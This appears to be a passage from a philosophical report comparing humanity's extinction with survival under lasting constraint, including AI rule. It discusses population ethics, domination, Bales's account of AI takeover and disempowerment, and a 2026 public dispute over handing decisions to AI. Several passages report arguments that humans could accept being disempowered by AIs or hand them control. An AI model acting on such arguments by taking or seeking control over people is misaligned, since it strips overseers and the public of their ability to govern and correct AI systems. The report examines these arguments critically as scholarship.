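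The asymmetry seems to favour extinction. The philosopher Nils Holtug argues that a few of the billions of people yet to be born would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, and the happiness of everyone else would count for nothing. As before, this argument applies only to the concentrated variant, since nobody in the spread variant has a miserable life.

Mogensen replies that the argument relies on the premise that adding something bad and something neutral must make things worse overall, and that people who accept the asymmetry have reason to reject this premise. The table shows one of Mogensen's examples. The numbers show each person's lifetime welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

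| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The argument has three steps:

1. Adding two modest lives adds only lives worth living. By the asymmetry, then, Afryea alone is not better than the second outcome.
2. The third outcome is better than the second. The same people exist in both, and Csaba gains four units while Beom-seok loses two.
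3. If Afryea alone were better than the third outcome, it would also be better than the second, which step 1 rules out. So Afryea alone is not better than the third outcome.

The third outcome adds a miserable life and a happy one to Afryea's, and the happy life stops the miserable one from making things worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things.

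"Neutral" here can't mean "exactly as good". Suppose that adding Beom-seok at welfare level 5 left the world exactly as good as before, and so did adding him at level 6. The two outcomes would then be equally good, although he would be better off in the second. Defenders of the asymmetry can say instead that the world with him is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without him.

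Applying Mogensen's reply to the concentrated variant means first comparing that variant with a future in which the same 133 billion people all have lives worth +1. The asymmetry implies that extinction is not better than this uniform future. If the concentrated variant is better than the uniform future, then extinction is not better than the concentrated variant either. But the concentrated variant is better only if raising 132 billion people from +1 to about +60 justifies lowering 1.3 billion people from +1 to −1,500. This trade is acceptable on the total view but not on a lexical threshold view. Someone who accepts the asymmetry because they take misery especially seriously may well reject the trade, and Mogensen's argument would then give them no reason to stop preferring extinction in this case.

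Adding a happy life can also cancel a benefit to someone else. In another of Mogensen's examples, Afryea could live alone at welfare level 5, Afryea could live at 6 and Beom-seok at 1, or both could live at 5. The third outcome is better than the second because its welfare is equally distributed and has a higher total. By the asymmetry, the third is not better than the first. So the second is not better than the first either, even though Afryea gains a unit of welfare and nobody is miserable.

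In the spread variant, the people alive when the constraint begins gain about 24 units each from survival. Earlier, that gain seemed enough to make survival better than extinction, even with happy future lives counting for nothing. If these people lost the gain and each later person gained one unit instead, the total would rise by over 100 billion units, so this second future would plausibly be better than the spread variant. By the asymmetry, however, it would not be better than extinction, because it only adds happy people. The spread variant would then not be better than extinction either, since it is plausibly worse than this second future. The asymmetry may therefore leave survival and extinction unranked.

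#### Benatar's antinatalism

Antinatalists go further than the asymmetry. As Roberts explains, they think extinction would be better even if all the additional people were happy and harmed nobody else. The philosopher David Benatar defends this position by arguing that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that starting any life that contains pain is a harm, which would apply to every life in the standard example.

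Mogensen objects by comparing two lives, each with two periods. Benatar accepts that a life with mild pleasure in both periods, scoring 1 and 1, would be no worse for the person than never existing. A life scoring 5 and then −1 seems better, because the great pleasure makes up for the slight pain, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To reject this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that a person can be better off by enduring some pain for greater happiness. The objection is strong for slight pain but weaker for the nine unbearable months in the spread variant, since some people would refuse that trade in their own lives.

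### Humanity as something worth preserving

Many people want humanity to continue but don't want as many people as possible to be alive at once. If the aim were only to create happy lives, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived at the same time and then died out or lived one generation after another. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues instead that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that people who recognise this value should want humanity to last. Fanciullo notes that Frick puts humanity in the same class as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone can want humanity to last without wanting more people alive at once, just as they can want a great cathedral to survive without wanting a thousand more of them.

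Frick finds this value in human capacities such as complex language, rational thought, moral sensitivity, art, science and a sense of history. People under lasting constraint could keep most of these. They could still write poems, argue about right and wrong, and study existing science, though a cap on technology might rule out the instruments they needed to learn more. Their sense of history would be easier to destroy. Frick imagines successive generations that do not know earlier ones existed, and thinks that much of what we mean by humanity would then be lost. Rulers who erased the record of a free past would come close to causing this.

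Frick also thinks that people have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on". The comfortable future that Nesov expects might meet this condition. A future under a regime that ruled by fear would not, and Frick's account would give little reason to prefer it to extinction. The standard example is harder to classify, because most of its people's time is good but they have no say over how they live together.

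Mogensen gives several reasons to doubt that this kind of argument can show that survival is better than extinction. First, if the procreation asymmetry is true, additional happy lives could swallow up the value of preserving humanity, just as they swallowed up Afryea's gain. This is especially a problem for Frick because he wants to combine the asymmetry with a case for survival.

Mogensen also doubts that the value of preservation could outweigh a future in which suffering predominates. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general bias towards keeping valuable things, but only those that are valuable on the whole. He didn't think people should preserve an unjust social arrangement merely because some aspect of it was good. Humanity might not qualify either if its continuation would produce more suffering than happiness. This doubt doesn't affect the standard example, whose sum is positive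 on the total view. The injustice of the constraint doesn't disqualify the people living under it either, because one can want to preserve them without wanting to preserve their rulers' arrangements.

Human conduct may be another reason not to treat humanity as worth preserving. Robert Nozick wrote that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would not be "a special tragedy", because the species had lost its worthy status. People have also driven many other species to extinction. If valuable things deserve preservation, other species do too, and humans are the main threat to them. A cap on technology might reduce this threat, but a cap at the 2026 level would still let people clear forests with chainsaws and fish with trawlers.

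These doubts weaken the claim that humanity's survival is good overall, but they don't show that humanity has no value of its own. Someone could still give that value enough weight to choose constrained survival when the welfare totals are close to zero.

### Projects that depend on successors

Samuel Scheffler once asked readers to imagine learning that everyone else on Earth would die thirty days after they themselves died naturally. He thought most people would find many of their activities less worth doing, even though their own lives would be no shorter. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that the wish for humanity to continue rests mainly on what people are already attached to, rather than on a duty to promote the good.

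The New Statesman (2020) describes the activities he has in mind. Some may reach their goals only after the people who began them have died. Others, such as philosophy, literature, sport and religion, belong to traditions that span many generations. Teachers and conservationists pass on what earlier people made or protected.

Lasting constraint would affect some of these activities more than others. A congregation could expect its descendants to keep its festivals. But if the rulers closed a field of medical research, a doctor who had spent years looking for a cure in that field would have successors who could not finish the work. People who had devoted themselves to building a democracy would be in a similar position. Extinction would end all of these projects, so on this account constrained survival usually preserves more of what people now care about.

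Scheffler wants later generations to live in conditions that allow them to flourish. If lasting constraint prevents that, neither survival nor extinction fulfils his wish, and the wish alone doesn't show which is worse. A priest might prefer extinction to a future in which rulers forced worshippers to renounce their faith, while a novelist might be glad of any readers at all.

How extinction happens also matters. If everyone died suddenly and without warning, nobody would have time to feel that their projects had become pointless, though the projects would still fail. If people stopped having children and slowly died out, many would spend decades knowing that they would have no successors.

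### Whom extinction wrongs

On Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, only the harm to existing people makes extinction wrong. Nobody can reject a principle on behalf of a person who will never exist, so the 133 billion lives in the standard example are not grounds for a complaint against extinction.

Once those people exist, however, they can complain about how others treat them. Someone born in the hundredth generation under constraint could object that the rulers have no good reason to deny her a say. She couldn't so easily object to humanity's survival, because without it she would never have been born. On this account, constrained survival is wrong because of how the rulers treat their subjects. Far more people could be wronged during a long survival than in a quick extinction, but that alone doesn't make survival the worse outcome.

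In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) draw on Parfit's idea that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If they are right, possible people might have some claim to be born, though perhaps a weaker one than existing people have to be helped. That claim would support constrained survival only for people whose lives would be good, so it would not support creating the 1% who are tortured in the concentrated variant.

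In another paper, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction would wrong people who are already dead, because earlier generations made sacrifices for posterity that extinction would make less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. This ambiguity matters a great deal if humanity survives under constraint. A woman who went hungry to feed her children may have wanted her family line to go on, and constrained survival would achieve that, but it would not preserve the freedom that a soldier died to secure for his country.

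#### What has to survive

Whether constrained survival counts as the survival of humanity depends on what "humanity" means. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns describes cases in which members of the species live on but humanity seems to have ended. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In another, called Hell on Earth, every human has a wretched life, perhaps because of a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that people who object to extinction would find such cases just as troubling, and proposes that humanity consists of human beings with reason, culture and flourishing.

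By that definition, people in the comfortable version of constraint would probably still count as humanity, while people who all lived in terror would not. The standard example is much closer to the first case than to Hell on Earth, because 89% of its people's time is good. A total cap on progress could still raise doubts about whether they count as humanity. Finneron-Burns considers humanity extinct in a case where one man and one woman survive a catastrophe but can't rebuild the population, partly because they couldn't continue scientific or cultural progress.

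The definition helps explain why some people think losing what is best about human life would be as bad as extinction, but it can't establish that they are right. A billion people who no longer counted as "humanity" could still enjoy their friends, or be in agony, and a comparison with extinction has to account for both.

### How ordinary people judge extinction

Schubert and colleagues asked people whether extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. They adapted Parfit's three outcomes, replacing the war that kills 99% of people with a catastrophe that kills 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the catastrophe that kills 80% and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted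 those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They ran the experiment with 1,251 British participants and 855 Americans, each of whom saw one of five versions:

- The basic version gave no information about the future.
- The animal version replaced humans with zebras.
- The sterilisation version made people unable to have children instead of killing them.
- The long-term version reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction.
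- The utopian version said that survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness, and would be much happier than people today.

The researchers also gave the basic and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who thought that reducing existential risk was the most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

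| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most of the public disagreed with Parfit when they read the basic version, but most agreed with him when they read about a utopian future. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that concern for the victims explains part of the difference, though the sterilisation result was not statistically significant in the American sample. The best evidence that the quality of the future matters comes from comparing the long-term and utopian versions. Both draw attention to the future, but describing it as wonderful raised the share who agreed with Parfit by about 27 percentage points in both public samples.

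In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad. The better respondents expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, they expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

Schubert and colleagues never described a bad or constrained future, so their results only suggest that people would mind extinction less if survival meant lasting constraint. The prospect of a very good future might make extinction seem worse even if a poor future would do little to make it seem better, for instance because people think almost any human future is worth having. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that survivors' descendants would live as in the standard example, and asking them to compare that future directly with extinction.

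In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample. Across the samples, 66% to 70% of participants thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The reasons against extinction they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

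Constrained survival would preserve much of the progress already made, even if it prevented more. The duty to protect future generations is harder to apply, because people could keep the species alive but fail to protect their descendants from those who ruled them.

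## Whether losing control is bad in itself

Someone can believe that losing control over the future would be a terrible loss for humanity and still think constrained survival is better than extinction. A great loss of agency makes constrained survival much worse than free survival, but extinction also leaves people with no agency. Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. Losing control makes survival worse than extinction only if domination is bad in itself, rather than just the lack of something good, and bad enough to outweigh whatever is good in dominated people's lives.

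An average year is worth +0.59 units in the standard example and about +0.94 in the free future used earlier. Neither figure includes any value for freedom itself. Suppose that freedom makes a difference of one unit a year, as much as a good year is worth. The table shows the results if having a say adds that unit to free lives, and if domination subtracts it from constrained ones.

| Effect of freedom | Free year | Constrained year | Extinction |
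|---|---|---|---|
| Having a say adds 1 | +1.94 | +0.59 | 0 |
| Being dominated subtracts 1 | +0.94 | −0.41 | 0 |

Freedom is better than constraint by 1.35 units a year in both rows. But constrained survival is better than extinction if having a say adds value, and worse if domination subtracts value, in which case the total is −4.1 trillion over 10,000 years.

How much people will pay for freedom, or how hard they will fight for it, is therefore weak evidence about extinction. It shows how much better a free life is than a constrained one, but not whether a constrained life is better or worse than no life. Better evidence comes from people who have compared a dominated life with no life at all. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, made this comparison in his *Narrative* (1845). At about twelve, he was living in Baltimore, where enslaved people ate and dressed better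 than on the plantations, but the thought of being a slave for life weighed on him. He often found himself "regretting my own existence", and believed he would have killed himself without the hope of becoming free. People who knew their constraint was permanent would have no such hope. Still, slavery included forced labour and the threat of the whip, so his testimony can't show how bad domination is without them.

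### What people would lose

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates power over others from power to act. Someone has power over others if they can get those people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Someone has power to act if they can do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer may gain power to act by becoming rich, and the patients gain it too by recovering. But nobody can gain illegitimate power over others without disempowering someone else.

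Bales uses the distinction to define three kinds of human disempowerment:

- Domination occurs when someone else has illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation occurs when people lose the ability to build a good life, for instance by getting food and shelter or forming friendships.
- Disenfranchisement occurs when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Some power over others is legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach uses the power for their benefit. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests.

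The table applies these definitions to versions of constrained survival and to extinction.

| Future | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort under AI rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neglect under AI rule | Yes, though the AIs rarely use their power | Yes | Yes |
| Fear under AI rule | Yes | For many people | Yes |
| Fear under human rulers | Yes | For many people | No |
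| Extinction | No | No | Yes |

Disenfranchisement can't be what makes constrained survival worse than extinction because, as Bales remarks, those who don't exist typically have no influence either. Someone who cares only about humans steering civilisation should see the two futures as equally bad, or prefer survival if there is any chance of humans regaining control. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence, so it doesn't occur under a human dictator, even though almost no one else has a say.

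Incapacitation can make lives very bad, but mostly by causing hunger, loneliness and illness, which the welfare totals already include. Of the three, only domination is present in every constrained future and absent from extinction. So if losing control is bad enough in itself to make extinction better than constrained survival, it must be because of domination.

A comfortable population might be dominated and still have a great deal of power to act. Bales points out that AIs could stop humans from becoming a threat by denying them only a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do with their citizens. People could then choose their work, friends and religion as freely as they do now.

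### The kind master

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, those comfortable subjects are unfree, though many people would call them free because nobody interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could start at any time. The slave has to keep the master's favor, and may flatter him or watch his moods. But a law can interfere with people without dominating them if they control the lawmakers. Pettit later gave the example of someone who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to open the cupboard tonight, the friend is only doing what the owner asked.

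On this account, a superintelligence that looked after humans well would be a kind master. Bales thinks very capable AIs with control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people even if they never used their power. But this isn't certain, since a group of AIs could set up institutions that stopped any of its members from controlling humans. For Pettit, it would presumably matter who could change those institutions. If the AIs could abolish them whenever they liked, people would still depend on the AIs' goodwill.

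An AI whose kindness could never change is a harder case. Its subjects would have less to fear than the slave does, because it could not turn cruel. If humans had designed its values and agreed to be bound by them, the arrangement would resemble handing over the key. But people born centuries later would never have agreed to it and could not revoke it.

Whether domination is a positive bad depends on why it matters. Pettit defends non-domination largely by its benefits. People who have it can plan without fearing someone's whims, don't need to flatter anybody, and can look others in the eye. Fear and humiliation are bad experiences, so a welfare total can include them. But people who seldom think about the power above them may rarely feel either, in which case losing these benefits gives little reason to prefer extinction.

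Pettit also wants states to promote non-domination, which could mean either of two aims with different implications here. If a state should reduce the number of dominated people, extinction would reduce that number to zero. If it should increase the number of people who enjoy non-domination, neither extinction nor constrained survival would help, because no one enjoys non-domination in either outcome. Pettit was writing about governments whose citizens would exist in any case, so he had little need to choose between these aims.

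### Dignity and injustice

Immanuel Kant distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value, from persons, who have a dignity beyond any price. In a 1793 essay he called a paternal government "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it treats its subjects as children who can't judge what is good for them. He would therefore object to such a government even if it made everyone happy.

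But people keep their dignity in Kant's sense however badly others treat them, so subjects whose rulers fail to respect it don't become worthless. Dignity also gives others a reason to respect existing people, but no obvious reason to create more people or fewer. It can explain why killing everyone and ruling everyone without their consent would both be wrong, but it doesn't show which outcome is worse.

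Kant comes closer to comparing lasting constraint with extinction in one passage of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. He rejects a proposal to spare condemned criminals who agree to dangerous medical experiments, and writes that without justice "there is no longer any value in human beings' living on the earth". If he meant this literally, a world without justice would be worth nothing, and so no better or worse than an empty one. Jaspers's belief that a life worth living requires freedom also leaves open how bad an unfree life would be, since it could fall short of being worth living by a little or by a lot.

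Mogensen considers a stronger idea, that justice is only the absence of injustice. Adding just dealings would then never improve an outcome, but every injustice would make it worse. People will inevitably commit further injustices as long as new people are born, so the total would be lowest if nobody else came into existence. This is the clearest way to make domination a positive bad. The standard example would contain about 133 billion people whose rulers wronged them all their lives, while a gentle, voluntary extinction might contain no comparable wrong. Mogensen stresses that extinction needn't be better overall, because justice isn't all that matters, and that philosophers have written almost nothing about how to add up injustices.

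The idea also counts against free futures. In any long free future, some people will cheat, exploit and imprison others. If no amount of welfare could make up for an injustice, that future would be worse than extinction too. So someone who thinks a free future is good and a constrained one is worse than extinction has to accept that welfare can outweigh some injustice, and it then matters how much harm domination does.

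In the standard example, domination makes survival worse than extinction if it harms each person by more than 0.59 units a year, or about 44 over a lifetime. In the comfortable case, where an average year is worth nearly +1, it would have to cancel almost everything good in a person's life. If suffering and domination both count double, the threshold in the standard example falls to about 0.15 units a year. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness, that example is below zero even without counting domination. Häyry, who treats thwarted autonomy as a harm as serious as suffering, refuses to make such calculations.

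One could try to avoid the pessimistic result by counting relationships as good when they are just, as well as bad when they are unjust. Mogensen describes a theory of this kind about equality, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls positive egalitarianism. If one person has a welfare level of 10 and 999 people have a level of 20, there are 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones, so the population may be good in terms of equality. Applied to power, the same method would count nearly universal subjection as very good in terms of equality, because a billion equally powerless people under one ruler form a billion unequal pairs and about 500 million billion equal ones. This suggests that counting pairs is a poor way to judge domination.

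### Autonomy as part of a good life

Some theories of welfare list several things that make a life go well, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy. If autonomy is on the list, lacking it makes a life worse, but the other items can still make that life good. Anyone who thinks losing control is bad in itself, beyond the loss of a good, has to count something such as subjection as a bad and explain why being under another's power is worse than simply having few choices. For example, a hermit on a barren island may have fewer choices than a comfortable subject, but no other person has taken choices away from the hermit.

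Constraint would also affect some kinds of autonomy more than others. A mild regime could leave people their personal autonomy, which covers decisions such as whom to marry and what to believe. Each person in a large democracy already has little political autonomy, since a single vote among a billion almost never changes the result, but citizens can remove their government if enough of them want to, and each counts as much as any other. People under lasting constraint would lose both this collective power and their equal share in it.

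The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Sen compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. Similarly, a person who ignores politics in a democracy has a capability that a person under constraint lacks, even if both live the same way day to day.

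Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, one of which is control over one's political and material environment. She holds that people need enough of each, and that plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. Excellent food and medicine would therefore not compensate people under constraint for lacking that control. Nussbaum does not conclude, however, that their lives would be worse than nothing. In a 1992 essay, she describes a lower threshold, beneath which a life is so impoverished that it isn't human at all, and a higher one, beneath which it is human but not good. People who could love, reason and play but not govern themselves would fall between the two. On this account, they would have a serious complaint against their rulers but little reason to wish they had never been born.

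### Achievement and the shape of history

Perfectionism is the view that excellence, for example in science, art, politics or sport, has value in addition to how well people's lives go for them. Mogensen discusses a version by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which the good is the development of capacities central to human nature. Unlike pleasure, which has pain as its opposite, this good seems to have no negative counterpart, because nobody can develop a capacity to a negative degree. A life without any achievement scores zero, so adding such lives can never lower the total.

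But it can lower the average, and Hurka thinks averaging is more plausible for achievement than for welfare. Mogensen illustrates this with the film director Francis Ford Coppola, who made *The Godfather*, its first sequel, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* between 1972 and 1979. Coppola's later films may be real achievements, but his career might have been greater if he had retired in 1980.

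Suppose that the roughly 120 billion people who have lived so far average 10 units of achievement each, and that the 133 billion people in the standard example average 4. Constrained survival would raise total achievement from 1.2 trillion to about 1.7 trillion, but the average over all of history would fall from 10 to 6.8. A perfectionist who judges history by its average achievement would then prefer humanity to end before the constraint begins, even if the later lives were comfortable and nobody minded having no say. Mogensen compares this to Achilles' choice at Troy between a short, glorious life and a long, contented one at home.

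Constraint could lower achievement. A cap on technology would close some fields of science, and people with no political power couldn't found or reform states. Hurka also holds that an achievement, such as climbing a particular mountain or proving a particular theorem, is most valuable the first time, and that repeating it eventually has no value. If people could attempt only what their ancestors had already done, they would run out of valuable achievements sooner.

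But the argument depends on what past people achieved. Most of them were farmers who couldn't read, so a literate population with modern medicine might raise the average even under constraint. Free people could lower the average if they preferred comfort to excellence, and the argument would then imply that extinction is better than a long free future too. Perfectionists who judge a history only by its greatest achievements have no reason to prefer extinction, because later mediocrity doesn't make those achievements less great.

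The comparison with Coppola also works less well for a species than for a career. He could retire from films and enjoy making wine, but humanity could not go on to anything else after extinction. It is harder still to see why 133 billion people should not exist merely because they would lower the average of a history that began long before them.

Another difficulty arises if constraint changes human nature. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Eloi are small, simple descendants of humans, adapted to an easy life. Rulers might produce such people by breeding their subjects for docility. Mogensen notes that Hurka's kind of perfectionism seems to imply that nothing regrettable has happened once the change is complete, because the new people fully develop the nature they have. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, as most readers will.

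### Contentment under constraint

Subjects might also grow content without any change in their nature. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. It forms without the fox's knowledge, unlike the preferences of someone who deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster suggests a condition that helps rule out such preferences: if a person is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the wish to do it. People under lasting constraint who say they don't want political power can't pass this test. They might sincerely dislike politics, as many free people do, but nobody could tell that dislike from an adaptive preference.

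Sen's example shows that contentment can hide deprivation. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows in that society were generally worse off. The women had apparently learned to expect little. Reports of happiness from people who had never known freedom might mislead in the same way, so an outsider would want to check what those people ate, how long they lived and what happened to those who complained.

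Correcting for adaptation lowers the estimate of how well people live, but not necessarily below zero. A widow whose health is worse than she admits may still have a life worth living. Adaptation also makes people somewhat better off, because someone who has stopped longing for something no longer suffers from the longing. The survey of people with locked-in syndrome suggests that many people who adapt to a great loss of control feel well and have not merely lowered their standards.

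In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state hardly relies on people adapting to their lives. It grows them in bottles, sorts them into castes before birth and teaches them in their sleep to like their place. A drug called soma removes any remaining unhappiness. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten rulers, explains that the state also restricts science because discoveries would threaten stability. John, a visitor who grew up outside this society, claims "the right to be unhappy", and later hangs himself.

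John's death doesn't show that life as a citizen of Huxley's state is worse than no life at all. He had read Shakespeare and loved people in ways the citizens couldn't, so he knew what was missing. The citizens mostly enjoy themselves, and even misfits are sent to islands where they can live among others like themselves. Readers who find the citizens' lives shallow, and would hate to see the world become like that, are comparing them with fuller lives. To prefer extinction, they would have to believe that it would be better for no one to exist than for billions of people to live shallow but pleasant lives.

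#### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and be in contact with reality. If he was right, something besides experience matters to them, and people under constraint could lack it without feeling any worse.

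Later experiments weakened this argument. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave or stay. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 50% of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco and 87% of those told they were really prisoners. If contact with reality mattered most, far more should have wanted to leave. Many people may refuse to enter Nozick's machine partly because they prefer whatever life they already have.

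Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the influence of this attachment to the familiar. In Nozick's version of the choice, 84% of his participants were against plugging in. Weijers then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and asked which would be better for him from now on. Slightly more than half chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) varied the device and found that 29% would use the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their actual abilities. People seem to care both about staying in touch with the world and about what they can really do in it.

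All of these experiments offered a real life as the alternative to the machine. They show that people value something besides pleasant experience, though less firmly than Nozick supposed. They don't show that a life with only pleasant experience is bad. De Brigard's prison scenario comes closest to comparing constraint with other options, and most participants preferred a pleasant illusion to a real prison. An experiment on this report's question would ask people to choose between the machine and never waking up. People under constraint would have an advantage over people in the machine, because their friends and children would be real.

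### Groups that lost power and lived well

Some groups in history have lost most of their power without losing their good lives. *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, notes that landowning aristocrats dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution but had become minor or irrelevant within one or two centuries. It argues from this history that humans could not keep control of an AI economy merely by owning its capital.

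A reader replied that peaceful disempowerment might not be bad, comparing humans to aristocrats during industrialization. Many aristocrats gained from industry as individuals, and some became industrialists. They could have slowed industrialization to protect their rank, but other people had interests too, and most of those people ended up better off. The reader thinks humans should likewise come to see sophisticated AIs as people with a claim to a share of the future, much as parents see their children.

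Other readers disputed how well the aristocrats did. One pointed out that their heirs are still rich on average. Another said that this counts only the families who survived, and listed the French royals, the Qing dynasty and Native American chiefs among those who lost everything. A third estimated that if even 0.1% of Britain's population still belonged to a landowning class like that of the eighteenth century, there would be about 68,000 of them, compared with the roughly 1,500 nobles mentioned in the earlier comment.

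Even the fortunate aristocrats are a poor model for people under lasting constraint, because they could still vote and had other options. British lords sat in Parliament throughout their decline and voted on the 1911 act that ended their veto over most laws. When most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999, they gained the right to vote for the House of Commons. The Earl of Home gave up his title in 1963 and won a seat in the Commons while prime minister. Aristocrats could also sell their land and invest in railways, or move abroad. People under lasting constraint could do nothing similar, since they would have no say in how they were ruled and could not join the group that ruled them.

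In Bales's terms, the aristocrats mostly lost power over other people and became more equal to them. Their case supports the view that a group can lose its superior position without suffering anything bad in itself, but it gives little reason to think the same is true of coming under someone else's power. The peasants and workers whom the aristocrats had ruled are a closer comparison for that, and they gained a great deal when that rule ended.

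The aristocrats also lived among people who still needed one another's work, a protection that people under lasting constraint would probably lack. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

Another reader asked whether the argument amounted to "advance capitulation" to whoever takes over, and joked that the author should hand over all his belongings. People can make any takeover look good by learning to value whoever wins, but that doesn't mean the winners will value them. If AIs are conscious and live well, their happiness counts for something. But they might be just as happy after human extinction, in which case their happiness gives no reason to prefer either future.

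### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever voluntarily give up some control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, which they said people should use if the evidence shows that they are safer.

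Mills also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Rival executives objected to the general idea, mostly without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson said Amodei had often argued for human control and the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

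Amodei rejected the report the day it appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that a more efficient central authority would not justify giving up self-determination. He said the report confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its story. Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less than their rhetoric implies, since Altman, who had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", holds a position much like the one Amodei states.

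Amodei's distinction resembles the distinction between power to act and power over others. Someone who lets their car drive itself can still choose where to go and can sell the car. People governed by an AI they cannot dismiss are under its power, even if it governs well. But delegating many small decisions to AI can add up to something like being governed by it, especially if people lose the skills or knowledge to take those decisions back.

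*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes the case for delegation more directly. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to AIs that share their aims could be a grave mistake. Such AIs might even increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want. The notes compare leaving big decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old. Parents overrule a ten-year-old, but they normally expect the child to grow up and take over, whereas people under lasting constraint would never take over.

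Mills reports that Amodei has also said there will be many cases in which people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anyone who wants this values control apart from its results. They can still see losing control as the absence of a good, rather than as bad in itself, because they are comparing people who decide for themselves with people who don't. None of the remarks that Mills and Castro report compares life under AI rule with extinction.

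On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two men would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew.

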